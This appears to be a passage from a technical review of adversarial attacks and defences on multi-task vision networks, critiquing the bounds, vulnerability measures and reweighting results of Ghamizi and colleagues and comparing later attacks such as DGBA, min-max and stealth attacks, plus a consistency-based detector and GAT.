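The choice of norm may matter less here than how much each attack could change the image. The paper gives the budget as 8/255 for both norms, while the thesis gives the L2 budget as 4, without a scale. In a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 13.9. An L2 budget of 8/255, or even of 4 on a 0–1 scale, therefore permits a much smaller change. Ghamizi noted in the thesis that the L2 attack did very little damage compared with the L∞ attack. The earlier claim therefore held where the attack was weak, and the theorem's straight-line approximation is most accurate for such attacks.

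Ghamizi and colleagues also tested L∞ budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale. They found no reliable benefit above 4, the budget at which Mao and colleagues had reported their gains.

According to the thesis, single-task and multi-task networks looked about equally robust after a few attack steps, but the differences between them widened as the attack went on. An attack on two tasks at once often stopped improving after 10 or 15 steps, while an attack on the main task alone kept doing more damage. With Euclidean depth as the main task, adding z-depth made the network 12% more robust than the single-task network, but adding surface normals made it 48% less robust.

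Ghamizi and colleagues trained pairs of the five tasks on five architectures and reported that about 80% of the multi-task networks built on ResNet50 and ResNet152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. The thesis tables give 31 out of 40 for those two architectures and 20 out of 60 for the other three, ResNet18, Xception and WideResNet50. ResNet50 and ResNet152 are larger than ResNet18, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because WideResNet50 has the most parameters of the five.

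### What one added task contributes

Ghamizi and colleagues proposed that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They defined marginal vulnerability as the change in a network's vulnerability when the attacker adds one more task to the set under attack. If V_N is the vulnerability of the average loss over N tasks and rᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the input, their bound for equal weights is

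V_N+1 − V_N ≤ ε · ( E‖r_N+1‖ + max E‖rᵢ‖ )

where the maximum runs over the N earlier tasks. They concluded that the increase depends on the vulnerability of the new task and of the weakest earlier task, and not on how many tasks there already are.

The bound cannot support that conclusion, because it limits how far vulnerability could rise without showing that it does rise. The right-hand side is never negative, so the bound would hold even if vulnerability fell. The bound is also very loose, because the proof replaces the difference between the two vulnerabilities with their sum.

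A tighter bound follows from the same definitions. With equal weights, the new combined gradient is N/(N + 1) times the old one plus 1/(N + 1) times the new task's gradient. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so

V_N+1 − V_N ≤ ( ε · E‖r_N+1‖ − V_N ) / (N + 1)

A new task can therefore raise the average vulnerability only if it is more vulnerable alone than the existing set of tasks. This supports part of what Ghamizi and colleagues argued, but the number of tasks now matters, because each added task can raise the average less as N grows.

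Suppose the first task's gradient has length 1 and the second task's gradient is at right angles to it.

| Length of the second gradient | Actual change in V | Tighter bound | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29ε | 0 | 2ε |
| 3 | +0.58ε | ε | 4ε |

Ghamizi and colleagues trained one network on five tasks and then added the tasks to the attack one at a time. Vulnerability often rose, and in the four published sequences most of the increase came when they added segmentation. They took this as evidence that segmentation was the most vulnerable task.

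A simpler explanation is that the tasks used different losses. Segmentation used a cross-entropy loss and the other tasks used absolute errors, so the rise in the combined loss depends on the units of each. Scaling also mattered in the thesis. Extra tasks brought no improvement when the losses were simply added, but vulnerability tended to fall when each loss had a weight of 1/N, except when the new task was segmentation or edge detection.

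Relative task vulnerability, which has no units, gives almost the opposite ranking. Segmentation has the lowest values of the five tasks, and under single-task PGD it was the best of the four auxiliary tasks for Euclidean depth, surface normals and edge detection. The same task can therefore look like the most harmful or the most helpful addition, depending on the measure.

### Large gains under PGD from changing the weights

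Since adding tasks with equal weights did not reliably help, Ghamizi and colleagues compared equal weights with a main-task weight of 1 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the pair of tasks. They called the unequal weights optimal and credited them to the creators of Taskonomy.

Mao and colleagues had used robust accuracy to choose between the same two auxiliary values. Ghamizi and colleagues trained their networks with an extended version of Mao and colleagues' code. If the weights came from that code, they had already been selected for good results under PGD, so further good results under PGD would be less surprising.

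Reweighting lowered relative vulnerability for all 20 pairs of the five tasks when PGD attacked only the main task. The table shows seven of these pairs, along with their results under Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack.

| Main task + auxiliary task | PGD, equal weights | PGD, reweighted | Auto-PGD, equal weights | Auto-PGD, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-depth + segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
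| z-depth + normals | 6.88 | 1.65 | 24.10 | 15.92 |
| Segmentation + z-depth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Euclidean depth + z-depth | 6.14 | 1.88 | 15.08 | 24.93 |
| Normals + z-depth | 9.48 | 9.46 | 17.76 | 17.14 |
| Edge detection + z-depth | 19.29 | 5.50 | 171.8 | 78.65 |
| Edge detection + Euclidean depth | 18.44 | 8.02 | 159.7 | 377.8 |

Reweighting appeared to make z-depth two to five times less vulnerable under PGD, but the advantage was no longer consistent under Auto-PGD. Relative vulnerability fell for 11 of the 20 pairs, rose for eight and stayed the same for one.

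Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that the reweighted networks were as vulnerable as the others. That fairly describes the overall pattern, but not every pair of tasks. With edge detection as the main task, reweighting more than halved vulnerability when the auxiliary task was z-depth, but more than doubled it when the auxiliary task was Euclidean depth.

Single-task networks give some idea of how much of this scatter is noise. They have no auxiliary weight to adjust, yet their values differ between the two halves of the published table. For edge detection alone, Auto-PGD gave 81.77 in one half and 68.06 in the other, a difference of 17%. The changes of more than 50% in the edge-detection pairs are larger, but without repeated training runs it is hard to tell whether the weights caused them.

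The measure also makes extreme values likely because it averages ratios. An image whose error rises from 0.001 to 1 contributes 999, while one whose error rises from 0.1 to 1 contributes 9. Edge detection had much smaller errors on unaltered images than the other tasks, so a few such images could greatly increase its average.

The segmentation figures have the opposite problem, because the error cannot exceed 1. In the thesis, a ResNet18 network trained only on segmentation had an error of 0.505 on unaltered images, so its relative vulnerability could not exceed about 0.98. Auto-PGD reached 0.89. All the segmentation networks were close to total failure, so a difference between 0.91 and 0.92 is very weak evidence of their relative robustness.

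### Whether a dominant task explains the drop

Ghamizi and colleagues attributed the results under PGD to attacks targeting the dominant task, the one that contributes most to the total loss. In their view, reweighting improved both accuracy and robustness by reducing this task's influence during training.

A dominant task does help explain another pattern in their results. On the equally weighted network for z-depth and segmentation, an attack on both tasks raised z-depth's relative vulnerability to only 1.99, compared with 5.74 for an attack on z-depth alone. The joint attack damaged segmentation almost as much (0.85) as an attack on segmentation alone did (0.86). Segmentation took up most of the joint attack's perturbation budget, as the steeper task did in the earlier two-task example.

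But the drop from 5.74 to 1.25 occurred when PGD attacked z-depth alone, so the segmentation loss could not have diverted the attack. The weights must have acted through training, by producing a network on which PGD did less damage.

Ghamizi and colleagues suspected gradient masking. If so, the gradients were probably still usable, because Auto-PGD also follows them and it succeeded. PGD's fixed steps of 2/255 more likely explain its failure. It may have stopped at poor local maxima that Auto-PGD could escape with its larger early steps and momentum.

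PGD was also weak on the single-task networks. For z-depth alone, relative vulnerability was 5.61 under PGD and 23.88 under Auto-PGD. Reweighting therefore worsened an existing weakness of the attack. The weight experiment did not include a gradient-free attack.

### How the error on unaltered images distorts the measure

Relative vulnerability, v, divides by the error on unaltered images (the clean error), so a network can appear more robust just because its clean error is higher. The thesis reports clean errors for the equally weighted networks, and they show that the problem is serious. The table covers edge detection on ResNet18 under single-task PGD. Its last column estimates the error under attack by multiplying the clean error by 1 + v. This estimate is rough because v is an average of ratios.

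| Auxiliary task | Clean error (× 100) | Relative vulnerability | Approximate error under attack (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.78 | 31.37 | 284 |
| Segmentation | 16.43 | 16.32 | 285 |
| z-depth | 10.30 | 26.85 | 287 |
| Euclidean depth | 10.49 | 25.43 | 277 |
| Normals | 11.68 | 26.62 | 323 |

With segmentation added, the network's error under attack was about the same, but its error without an attack had nearly doubled, which made its vulnerability appear to halve.

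One Xception network gives a more extreme example. With z-depth added, its clean error on edge detection was about 258 times that of the single-task network, which suggests that training had failed. Yet its relative vulnerability was 0.15, compared with 193.38 for the single-task network, so it was far more robust by this measure.

On WideResNet50, all five networks had a segmentation error of roughly 94% or 95% under attack. Every auxiliary task seemed to protect segmentation because it lowered relative vulnerability from 1.01 to between 0.67 and 0.75, but it also raised the clean error from about 47% to between 54% and 56%.

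Ghamizi did not list clean errors for the reweighted networks, so nobody can convert the main comparison into absolute errors from the published figures. For z-depth, the clean error would have had to triple to account for the whole drop from 5.74 to 1.25. This seems unlikely, since reweighting gave z-depth a larger share of the total weight.

Comparing two attacks on the same network avoids the problem, because the clean error is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. The error under attack is 1 + v times the clean error. On the equally weighted network for z-depth and segmentation, this multiple was 6.74 under PGD and 18.17 under Auto-PGD, so Auto-PGD produced about 2.7 times as much error. On the reweighted network, the multiples were 2.25 and 19.27, so Auto-PGD produced about 8.6 times as much. PGD therefore missed far more of the possible damage on the reweighted network, and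 that network's apparent robustness was largely due to the weakness of the attack.

### The Weighted Gradient attack

Auto-PGD was an existing attack. Ghamizi and colleagues also designed their own, the Weighted Gradient attack (WGD), which was meant to damage every targeted task, including those that contribute little to the total loss. The algorithm in the thesis works as follows:

1. Start from a random point near the original image and record each targeted task's loss, Lᵢ(0).
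2. At step t, divide each task's current loss by its starting value: L̃ᵢ = Lᵢ(t)/Lᵢ(0). The algorithm adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Divide each ratio by the average ratio over the tasks: rᵢ = L̃ᵢ / average(L̃).
4. Multiply each task's gradient by rᵢ and add the results.
5. Scale the combined gradient to unit length, add momentum, take a step, and project the image back into the perturbation budget.
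6. Repeat for the chosen number of steps and restarts, and keep the most successful image.

The ratio rᵢ comes from *GradNorm* (2017), a method that adjusts loss weights during ordinary training so that tasks learn at similar rates. Losses fall during training, so a task with a high ratio has improved less than the others, and GradNorm gives it a larger gradient, as the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains.

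GradNorm does not use the ratio directly as a weight. The algorithm in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce

Σ | Gᵢ − Ḡ · rᵢ^α |

where Gᵢ is the size of the gradient of task i's weighted loss with respect to some of the shared parameters, Ḡ is the average of these sizes, and α controls how strongly the method favours slow tasks.

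An attack raises losses, which reverses the meaning of the ratio. A smaller L̃ᵢ means that the attack has raised task i's loss by a smaller factor, although Ghamizi and colleagues wrote that it means the task is faster to perturb. As published, WGD therefore gives more weight to the tasks it has already damaged most.

For example, suppose two tasks both start with a loss of 1. If training lowers the losses to 0.4 and 0.2, the ratios rᵢ are 1.33 and 0.67, and GradNorm gives more weight to the first task, which has improved less. If an attack raises the losses to 4 and 2, the ratios are the same, but WGD now gives more weight to the task that the attack has already damaged more. To balance the damage, the attack should use the inverse of each ratio, which would give the second task twice the weight of the first.

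The ratios also do not correct for differences in units. At the starting point every L̃ᵢ is about 1, so all tasks get equal weights, and a task whose loss has a much steeper gradient still determines the direction.

WGD was nevertheless much stronger than PGD. On the equally weighted network for z-depth and segmentation, it gave z-depth a relative vulnerability of 12.86, compared with 5.74 under PGD. Reweighting lowered the WGD figure only slightly, to 12.66. Over all 20 pairs, the reweighted networks were more vulnerable than the equally weighted ones in 13 cases, less vulnerable in six and equally vulnerable in one.

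The task weights cannot be the main reason for WGD's strength. With only one task, the task's ratio equals the average, so its weight is always 1. Yet on single-task networks, WGD raised relative vulnerability from 5.61 to 13.57 for z-depth and from 22.57 to 90.19 for edge detection. Momentum, restarts or other differences in the search must have caused these increases. The WGD results are evidence that tests with PGD overstated the benefit of reweighting, but not that an attacker needs to set task weights.

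### Choosing auxiliary tasks

Ghamizi and colleagues still saw a use for multi-task learning. In an early version of the paper, they ended by recommending that designers choose auxiliary tasks carefully and adjust their weights. In the final version, they dropped that sentence and presented adding less vulnerable tasks as the only workable way to improve robustness, because for every single-task network, at least one multi-task network with the same main task was less vulnerable.

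Their own table contains an exception. Under Auto-PGD with equal weights, the relative vulnerability of edge detection rose from 81.77 alone to between 135.4 and 171.8 with any of the four auxiliary tasks. For segmentation, the best improvement was from 0.89 to 0.88, which is too small to matter.

Depth estimation provides the most convincing gain. Adding Euclidean depth to z-depth lowered relative vulnerability from 23.88 to 13.50 under Auto-PGD and from 13.57 to 12.39 under WGD. The reweighted network scored a similar 13.08 under Auto-PGD. The thesis reports a clean error for z-depth of 97.5 without Euclidean depth and 98.5 with it, so the small rise in clean error does not explain the improvement. With equal weights, adding z-depth to Euclidean depth also lowered relative vulnerability under Auto-PGD, from 20.15 to 15.08, but the reweighted network scored 24.93.

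These two tasks are almost the same, since both estimate distance from the camera. The result therefore conflicts with the prediction from Mao and colleagues' theorem that the least related tasks help most. It also only weakly supports the advice to add less vulnerable tasks, because the two depth tasks were about equally vulnerable.

Testing every combination of tasks on a large network takes a lot of computation, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for less demanding ways to predict relative vulnerability. They measured each method by its correlation with the full result, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Stopping training after 50 of the 150 passes through the data gave a correlation of 0.55. Using ResNet18 to predict the results for ResNet50 gave 0.94, and using the error on unaltered images gave 0.98.

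The correlation of 0.94 overstates how much the ResNet18 results would help a designer, because it pools different main tasks. Edge detection has a relative vulnerability above 15 on both architectures and segmentation's is below 1, so the correlation would be high even if the ResNet18 results were useless for choosing an auxiliary task. A designer has usually already chosen the main task and needs to compare auxiliary tasks for it.

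A rough check using the thesis tables gives a correlation of 0.91 between the ResNet18 and ResNet50 results across all 25 networks. Within each main task, the correlation is 0.91 for z-depth, 0.71 for segmentation, 0.67 for normals, 0.62 for edge detection and −0.06 for Euclidean depth. These values are imprecise because there are only five networks per task, but most are clearly lower than the overall correlation. When Euclidean depth was the main task, edge detection was the worst auxiliary task on ResNet18 but the best on ResNet50.

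Using clean error as a guide has another drawback, because relative vulnerability is calculated from it. In the edge-detection table above, the network with the lowest clean error had the highest relative vulnerability, and the one with the highest clean error had the lowest. Choosing the auxiliary task with the lowest clean error would therefore have selected the network that looked least robust.

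### Auxiliary tasks in adversarial training

The choice of task also mattered when Ghamizi combined auxiliary tasks with adversarial training. Each network classified photographs and learned one extra task: solving a jigsaw made from the image, sorting the classes into broader groups, or predicting how far the image had been rotated. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

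| Training data and network | No extra task | Jigsaw | Broader groups | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 27.01% | 29.63% | 32.54% | 13.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of the data | 14.27% | 11.63% | 15.00% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 36.29% | 15.99% | 34.44% | 25.72% |
| STL-10 | 19.40% | 12.78% | 20.02% | 17.64% |

Only four of the 12 combinations did better than training without an auxiliary task, and two of those gained less than a point. Several of the others did much worse. The largest gain was 5.5 points, but the same auxiliary task lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on the wider network.

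Loss weights also had a large effect here, at least under PGD. Ghamizi compared five methods of combining the losses with the broader-groups task on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD ranged from 35.6% to 48.4%, depending only on the method. Ghamizi did not report AutoAttack results for each method, so it is unclear how much of this 12.8-point range was real robustness.

A follow-up, *GAT* (2023), reports that guided auxiliary tasks raised robust AUC on a chest X-ray dataset from 50% to 83%. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a disease above one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. The thesis gives the same two figures for one pair of tasks, in which a network that detects atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) also learns to predict the patient's sex. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, adding the same auxiliary task lowered robust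 AUC from 55.7% to 31.5%.

The thesis results for X-rays also suggest that the attack was weak. In seven of the 21 networks, AUC was higher under attack than without one. For atelectasis with the rotation task, it rose from 74.5% to 78.3%. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so a successful attack should never raise the score. Unless the two scores came from different images, ten steps of PGD were less effective in these cases than leaving the images unchanged.

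## Attacks that set their own task weights, 2023–2026

Mao et al. and Ghamizi et al. usually attacked several tasks at once by maximising the sum of the tasks' losses. In the earlier two-task example, such an attack left the main task unharmed because the other task had the steeper loss. Newer attacks adjust the task weights during the search so that no single task dominates it. They are better tests of a system that must keep performing several tasks, but their results still depend on how the tester combines the damage to different tasks into one number.

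### Why a plain sum spares some tasks

Zhang and colleagues, who last revised their 2023 paper in December 2025, trained networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with depth measurements. Each network labelled objects (segmentation), estimated depth and predicted surface normals. Attacking the unweighted sum of the three losses damaged the tasks in a similar pattern to attacking segmentation alone, which suggests that segmentation's gradients dominated the sum.

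To compare attacks, they calculated the percentage by which each attack worsened each score, then averaged these percentages within each task and across tasks. This average gives some tasks more influence than others, because a segmentation score can fall by at most 100% but a depth error can rise without limit.

They also searched for the best fixed weights, in steps of 0.1 and with at least 0.1 for each task. For all 25 networks, under both PGD and Auto-PGD, the best setting gave segmentation the minimum weight of 0.1. In 43 of the 50 cases, it gave depth the maximum of 0.8. Equal weights were therefore far from the best choice for increasing average damage, partly because large depth errors raise that average.

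### Dividing each gradient by its loss

Zhang and colleagues' Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA) aims to raise every loss in proportion to its starting value. For N tasks, it looks for the step that maximises

(1/N) Σ [ Lᵢ(x + ηβ) − Lᵢ(x) ] / Lᵢ(x)

Here η is the size of the step, and β contains −1, 0 or 1 for each pixel value, meaning that the attack lowers it, leaves it alone or raises it. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so DGBA replaces each rise in loss with its straight-line approximation, ηβ · ∇Lᵢ(x). After dropping the constants, the problem is to maximise

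β · Σ ∇Lᵢ(x) / Lᵢ(x), with every entry of β equal to −1, 0 or 1.

This is an integer linear program, a type of problem that is often hard to solve. This one is easy because each pixel value contributes separately to the total, so the best choice for each is the sign of its own coefficient:

β = sign( Σ ∇Lᵢ(x) / Lᵢ(x) )

The result is the FGSM step with each task's gradient divided by that task's loss. An attacker can use the same combined gradient in PGD or Auto-PGD with almost no extra computation.

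Suppose the segmentation loss is 2 and the depth loss is 0.1, and their gradients at one pixel are +3 and −0.5. The plain sum is +2.5, so an ordinary attack brightens the pixel. DGBA divides each gradient by its loss before adding, which gives 3/2 − 0.5/0.1 = −3.5, so it darkens the pixel. If the designer had measured depth in units a hundred times smaller, the depth loss would be 10 and its gradient −50. The plain sum would change to −47, but DGBA would still get −3.5.

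In later steps, DGBA divides by the current loss instead of the starting loss. Since ∇L/L is the gradient of log L, the attack increases the sum of the log losses, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. A task's weight shrinks as its loss grows. WGD does the opposite, a fault that Zhang and colleagues also noticed. But dividing by the loss can give an enormous weight to a task whose loss is close to zero.

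Zhang and colleagues made an error in calculating that the straight-line approximation was off by less than 0.4%. Their bound multiplies the largest curvature by the number of altered pixel values, but it should use the square of that number, because the curvature term covers every pair of values. Their results also show strong curvature. On a network whose tasks shared all five blocks of layers, DGBA did 39.4% average damage with one FGSM step and 88.5% with PGD, whose extra steps would have added little if the losses had been nearly linear. DGBA works despite this curvature because it recomputes the gradients at every step.

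### Results on NYUv2 and Tiny-Taskonomy

The table gives the average damage, in percent, to four of the NYUv2 networks under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The "sum of signs" attack reduces each task's gradient to its signs before adding, so that all tasks have equal weight at every pixel.

| Blocks shared by all three tasks | Segmentation only | Normals only | Depth only | Plain sum | Sum of signs | DGBA |
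|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 28.2 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 50.5 | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| 3 of 5 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 100.4 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 103.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 92.0 | 58.3 | 84.8 | 90.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 46.7 | 53.4 | 105.7 | 58.8 | 83.6 | 88.5 |

DGBA did 18 to 47 points more damage than the plain sum on all 25 networks. This is clear evidence that attacks on a plain sum underestimate how much harm a single change can do across tasks. The sum of signs achieved about four-fifths of this improvement on the networks in the table, so most of the improvement came from stopping the largest gradient from dominating, and less from the exact weights.

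DGBA compares less favourably with single-task attacks. An attack on depth alone did more average damage than DGBA on nine of the 25 networks under PGD and on ten under Auto-PGD, including the four networks with the most sharing. A higher average doesn't mean that the damage was more even across tasks, because depth errors have no upper limit and a very large one can make up for modest damage elsewhere. The largest advantage that Zhang and colleagues reported for DGBA, 80.41 points, is over an attack on segmentation alone, the weakest attack on that network.

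On Tiny-Taskonomy, with five tasks, DGBA did more damage than the plain sum on six of the eight networks in the main comparison. Under PGD, it led by 4 to 15 points at a budget of 8, where both attacks did well over 200% average damage, and by 15 to 22 points at a budget of 4. Balancing therefore seems to matter more when the attacker can change less. On the fully shared network, however, the plain sum led by 35 points at a budget of 8.

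### Shared layers and adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far an attack on one task spreads to the others. They divided the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the targeted task. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio rose from 0.02 when the tasks had separate networks to 0.46 when they shared all five blocks. It rose from 0.17 to 0.53 for attacks on surface normals, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for attacks on depth.

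This weakens the idea that a car could fall back on its depth estimates when an attack has corrupted its object labels. If both tasks use the same layers, an attack on one is more likely to harm the other too.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that sharing makes the whole network more vulnerable, but their evidence for this is mixed. Under the Auto-PGD version of DGBA, average damage on NYUv2 was 87.6% with no sharing, 122.5% when the tasks shared three of the five blocks, and 108.6% with full sharing. On Tiny-Taskonomy, the fully shared network had the least damage of the eight, 192.9% compared with 270.3% for separate networks.

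Adversarial training reduced the damage much more than any choice of parameter sharing did. Zhang and colleagues trained fully shared NYUv2 networks on examples from five attacks, and the average damage under DGBA fell from 88.5% to between 16.6% and 29.3%. DGBA was still the strongest of the five attacks on every network, but it did at most 3.5 points more damage than the plain sum, and usually less than 2 points more. Training on DGBA's balanced examples gave no advantage over training on the plain sum's examples, since DGBA did 16.6% damage to both networks.

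Part of this improvement may only reflect worse scores on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowered those scores by about 14% to 17% on average. All the attacks in this comparison were versions of PGD.

### Raising the weight of the lowest loss

Another approach is to keep shifting weight towards whatever is hardest to attack. It goes back to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), who wanted one altered image to fool several classifiers. Their attack alternates between taking one PGD step on the weighted sum of the losses and raising the weights of the classifiers that are still resisting.

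On MNIST, with four classifiers and an L∞ budget of 0.2, PGD with equal weights fooled all four classifiers on 48.2% of the images. It nearly always fooled two of them, but the other two kept accuracies of 41.1% and 35.0%. When the attack changed the weights as it ran, those accuracies fell to 7.4% and 5.8%, and it fooled all four on 90.2% of the images. When Wang and colleagues instead fixed the weights at the average values the attack had settled on, the success rate was 77.8%. Good average weights therefore helped, and adapting the weights during each attack helped further.

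Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization*, presented at the ICASSP conference in 2025, applied this method to networks with several tasks. For k tasks, the attack solves

maximise over δ, minimise over w: Σ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) + (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/k‖²

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Without the last term, the minimisation would put all the weight on the task with the lowest loss. The constant γ controls how strongly that term pulls the weights back towards equality. After each PGD step, the attack updates the weights by

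wᵢ ← wᵢ − α · ( Lᵢ + γ(wᵢ − 1/k) )

and then projects them back to the nearest valid set of weights. Suppose that three tasks have equal weights and losses of 2, 1 and 0.3, and that α is 0.1. Subtracting a tenth of each loss gives 0.133, 0.233 and 0.303, which add up to 0.67. The projection adds 0.11 to each, so the new weights are 0.243, 0.343 and 0.413.

The rule as published compares the raw losses, not how much the attack has raised each one. That made sense for Wang and colleagues, whose losses were all of the same kind. But segmentation, depth and surface normals have losses in different units, so the task with the lowest loss is not necessarily the one the attack has harmed least. Measuring depth in smaller units would raise its loss and reduce its weight in the attack. Dividing each loss by its value on the unaltered image would avoid this.

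Guo and colleagues reported the damage to the least-harmed task, which is more useful than the average damage when an attacker needs every task to fail. For scores where lower is better, they divided the increase by the score after the attack, so the damage stays below 100%. The table gives this figure for L∞ attacks, with the budget on the 0–255 scale. "Divided by loss" weights each task by one over its loss, which is the idea behind DGBA.

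| Dataset and budget | Equal weights | Divided by loss | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, 1 | 21.5% | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| NYUv2, 4 | 44.7% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| NYUv2, 8 | 50.2% | 55.7% | 65.0% |
| Cityscapes, 1 | 28.6% | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| Cityscapes, 4 | 77.3% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| Cityscapes, 8 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% |

The min-max attack had the highest damage on its least-damaged task in all 12 settings that Guo and colleagues tried, including four with L2 budgets. Compared with equal weights, it raised that figure by 8 to 15 points on NYUv2 but often by only a point or two on Cityscapes. Dividing by the loss did worse than equal weights in three of the six Cityscapes settings. The min-max attack still damaged some tasks more than others. On NYUv2 with a budget of 4, it caused about 79% damage to both segmentation and depth, compared with 58% to surface normals.

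### An attack that harms one task and spares the rest

An attacker may also want to ruin one task without making any other task worse. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* by maximising a weighted sum of the task losses. The targeted task has a positive weight and the others have negative weights, so the attack pushes the other losses down.

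After each step, the attack changes the weight of every non-targeted task by

wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · ( Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x) )

If the attack has raised a task's loss, the bracket is positive and the weight becomes more negative, which protects that task more strongly in the next step. Once the loss is back to its original value or lower, the attack reduces λᵢ, so later adjustments are smaller.

The table shows an attack on segmentation on NYUv2, with an L∞ budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale.

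| Attack | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error | Surface-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Ordinary attack on segmentation | 17.04 | 63.80 | 30.97 |
| Stealth attack on segmentation | 18.33 | 37.45 | 23.31 |

The stealth attack cut the segmentation score by 61%, while the depth and surface normal results improved slightly. The average damage across the three tasks, calculated as in the min-max tests, was about 17%, compared with 41% for the ordinary attack. A tester who saw only the average would think the network much safer against the stealth attack, although that attack damaged segmentation almost as badly as the ordinary one.

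On Cityscapes, the stealth attack harmed its target more than the ordinary single-task attack did at the same budget. It left segmentation with an mIoU of 17.1%, compared with 20.5% under the single-task attack, and part segmentation (labelling the parts of objects) with 18.2%, compared with 21.7%. Guo and colleagues did not explain why. The additional terms may have steered PGD away from poor local maxima, as an extra term did in Sriramanan and colleagues' attack.

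A tester who attacks only the main-task loss can therefore miss damage that a combined loss, even one with negative weights, would reveal.

### A detector that compares the tasks

If an attack harms one task and leaves another intact, the outputs of the two tasks should disagree. Chen and colleagues used this idea in 2026 to detect attacks on driving scenes. Their method compares boxes from an object detector with masks from a segmentation network. A box and a mask match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a match and the share of masks with a match. With eight boxes, ten masks and six matches, the shares are 0.75 and 0.6, and the score is 0.67. The method counts an image as attacked if its score is below a set threshold.

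The best pairs of networks distinguished unaltered images from attacked ones with an AUC of 99.9%, under 40 steps of PGD on only one of the two tasks, with a budget of 16/255. All 30 pairs exceeded 85%. The best pairs had similar architectures. Attacks transferred easily between them but produced different false objects in each network's output, so the outputs still disagreed.

Chen and colleagues did also test an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker maximises

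β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

where L_con measures how similar the two networks' candidate objects are, and L_det and L_seg are the losses of the two tasks. The average consistency score was 0.91 on unaltered images, at most 0.10 when the attack targeted one task, 0.34 when it targeted the sum of both losses, and 0.52 with the consistency term. The informed attack still nearly destroyed both tasks, leaving scores of 1.2 for detection and 2.7 for segmentation, out of 29.8 and 19.8. With β at 0.995, the detector's AUC was 0.95.

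This test is adaptive but not very demanding. The attack used fixed weights for terms on different scales. L_con also compares candidate objects before the networks discard duplicates, whereas the detector scores the final boxes and masks. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a better attack loss might work better. The attack also tried to cause as many errors as possible, and many errors are hard to keep consistent. An attacker who only wanted to hide one pedestrian from both networks would need to change far less, which might hardly affect the scene's consistency score.

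### GAT and weights from multi-objective optimisation

Defenders can also let an algorithm set the weights during training. *GAT* (guided adversarial training) adds auxiliary tasks to a classifier and trains on unaltered and adversarial images at once, so each task contributes two losses, one for each version of the image. It creates the adversarial images with ten steps of PGD on the main task alone. The auxiliary parts of the network can be removed after training.

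GAT chooses the weights for every batch with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). If gᵢ is the gradient of loss i with respect to the shared parameters, MGDA solves

minimise over α: ‖ Σ αᵢgᵢ ‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

A small enough step against the shortest combination lowers every loss, unless that combination is zero. In that case, the network has reached a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters can improve all the losses to first order.

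For example, the shortest combination of the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) is (0.8, 0.4), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the second loss would fall four times as fast as the first. MGDA thus gives the larger weight to the smaller gradient and keeps the steeper loss from dominating the update, much as DGBA does in an attack.

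However, a network at a Pareto-stationary point is not necessarily robust. It can be highly accurate on unaltered images yet have no resistance to attack, as long as every improvement in robustness would lower that accuracy. MGDA finds a compromise among the losses but does not prioritize the main task's robustness.

GAT also adds a penalty for each pair of task gradients:

(1 − cos²φ) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

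where φ is the angle between them. The penalty is 0 if the gradients point the same way. For gradients of equal length, it is 1 at a right angle and 2.25 at 120 degrees. The motivation was a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between this quantity and robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks. For networks with ordinary training, the correlation was −0.45. A correlation across networks does not establish that lowering the penalty makes a given network more robust, and a penalty on gradients could also make gradient attacks less effective.

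On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained with GAT had a reported robust accuracy of 56.2%, 3.1 to 26.4 points higher than with eight other kinds of adversarial training. With limited training data, robust accuracy rose from 11% to 42%, according to the *GAT* abstract.

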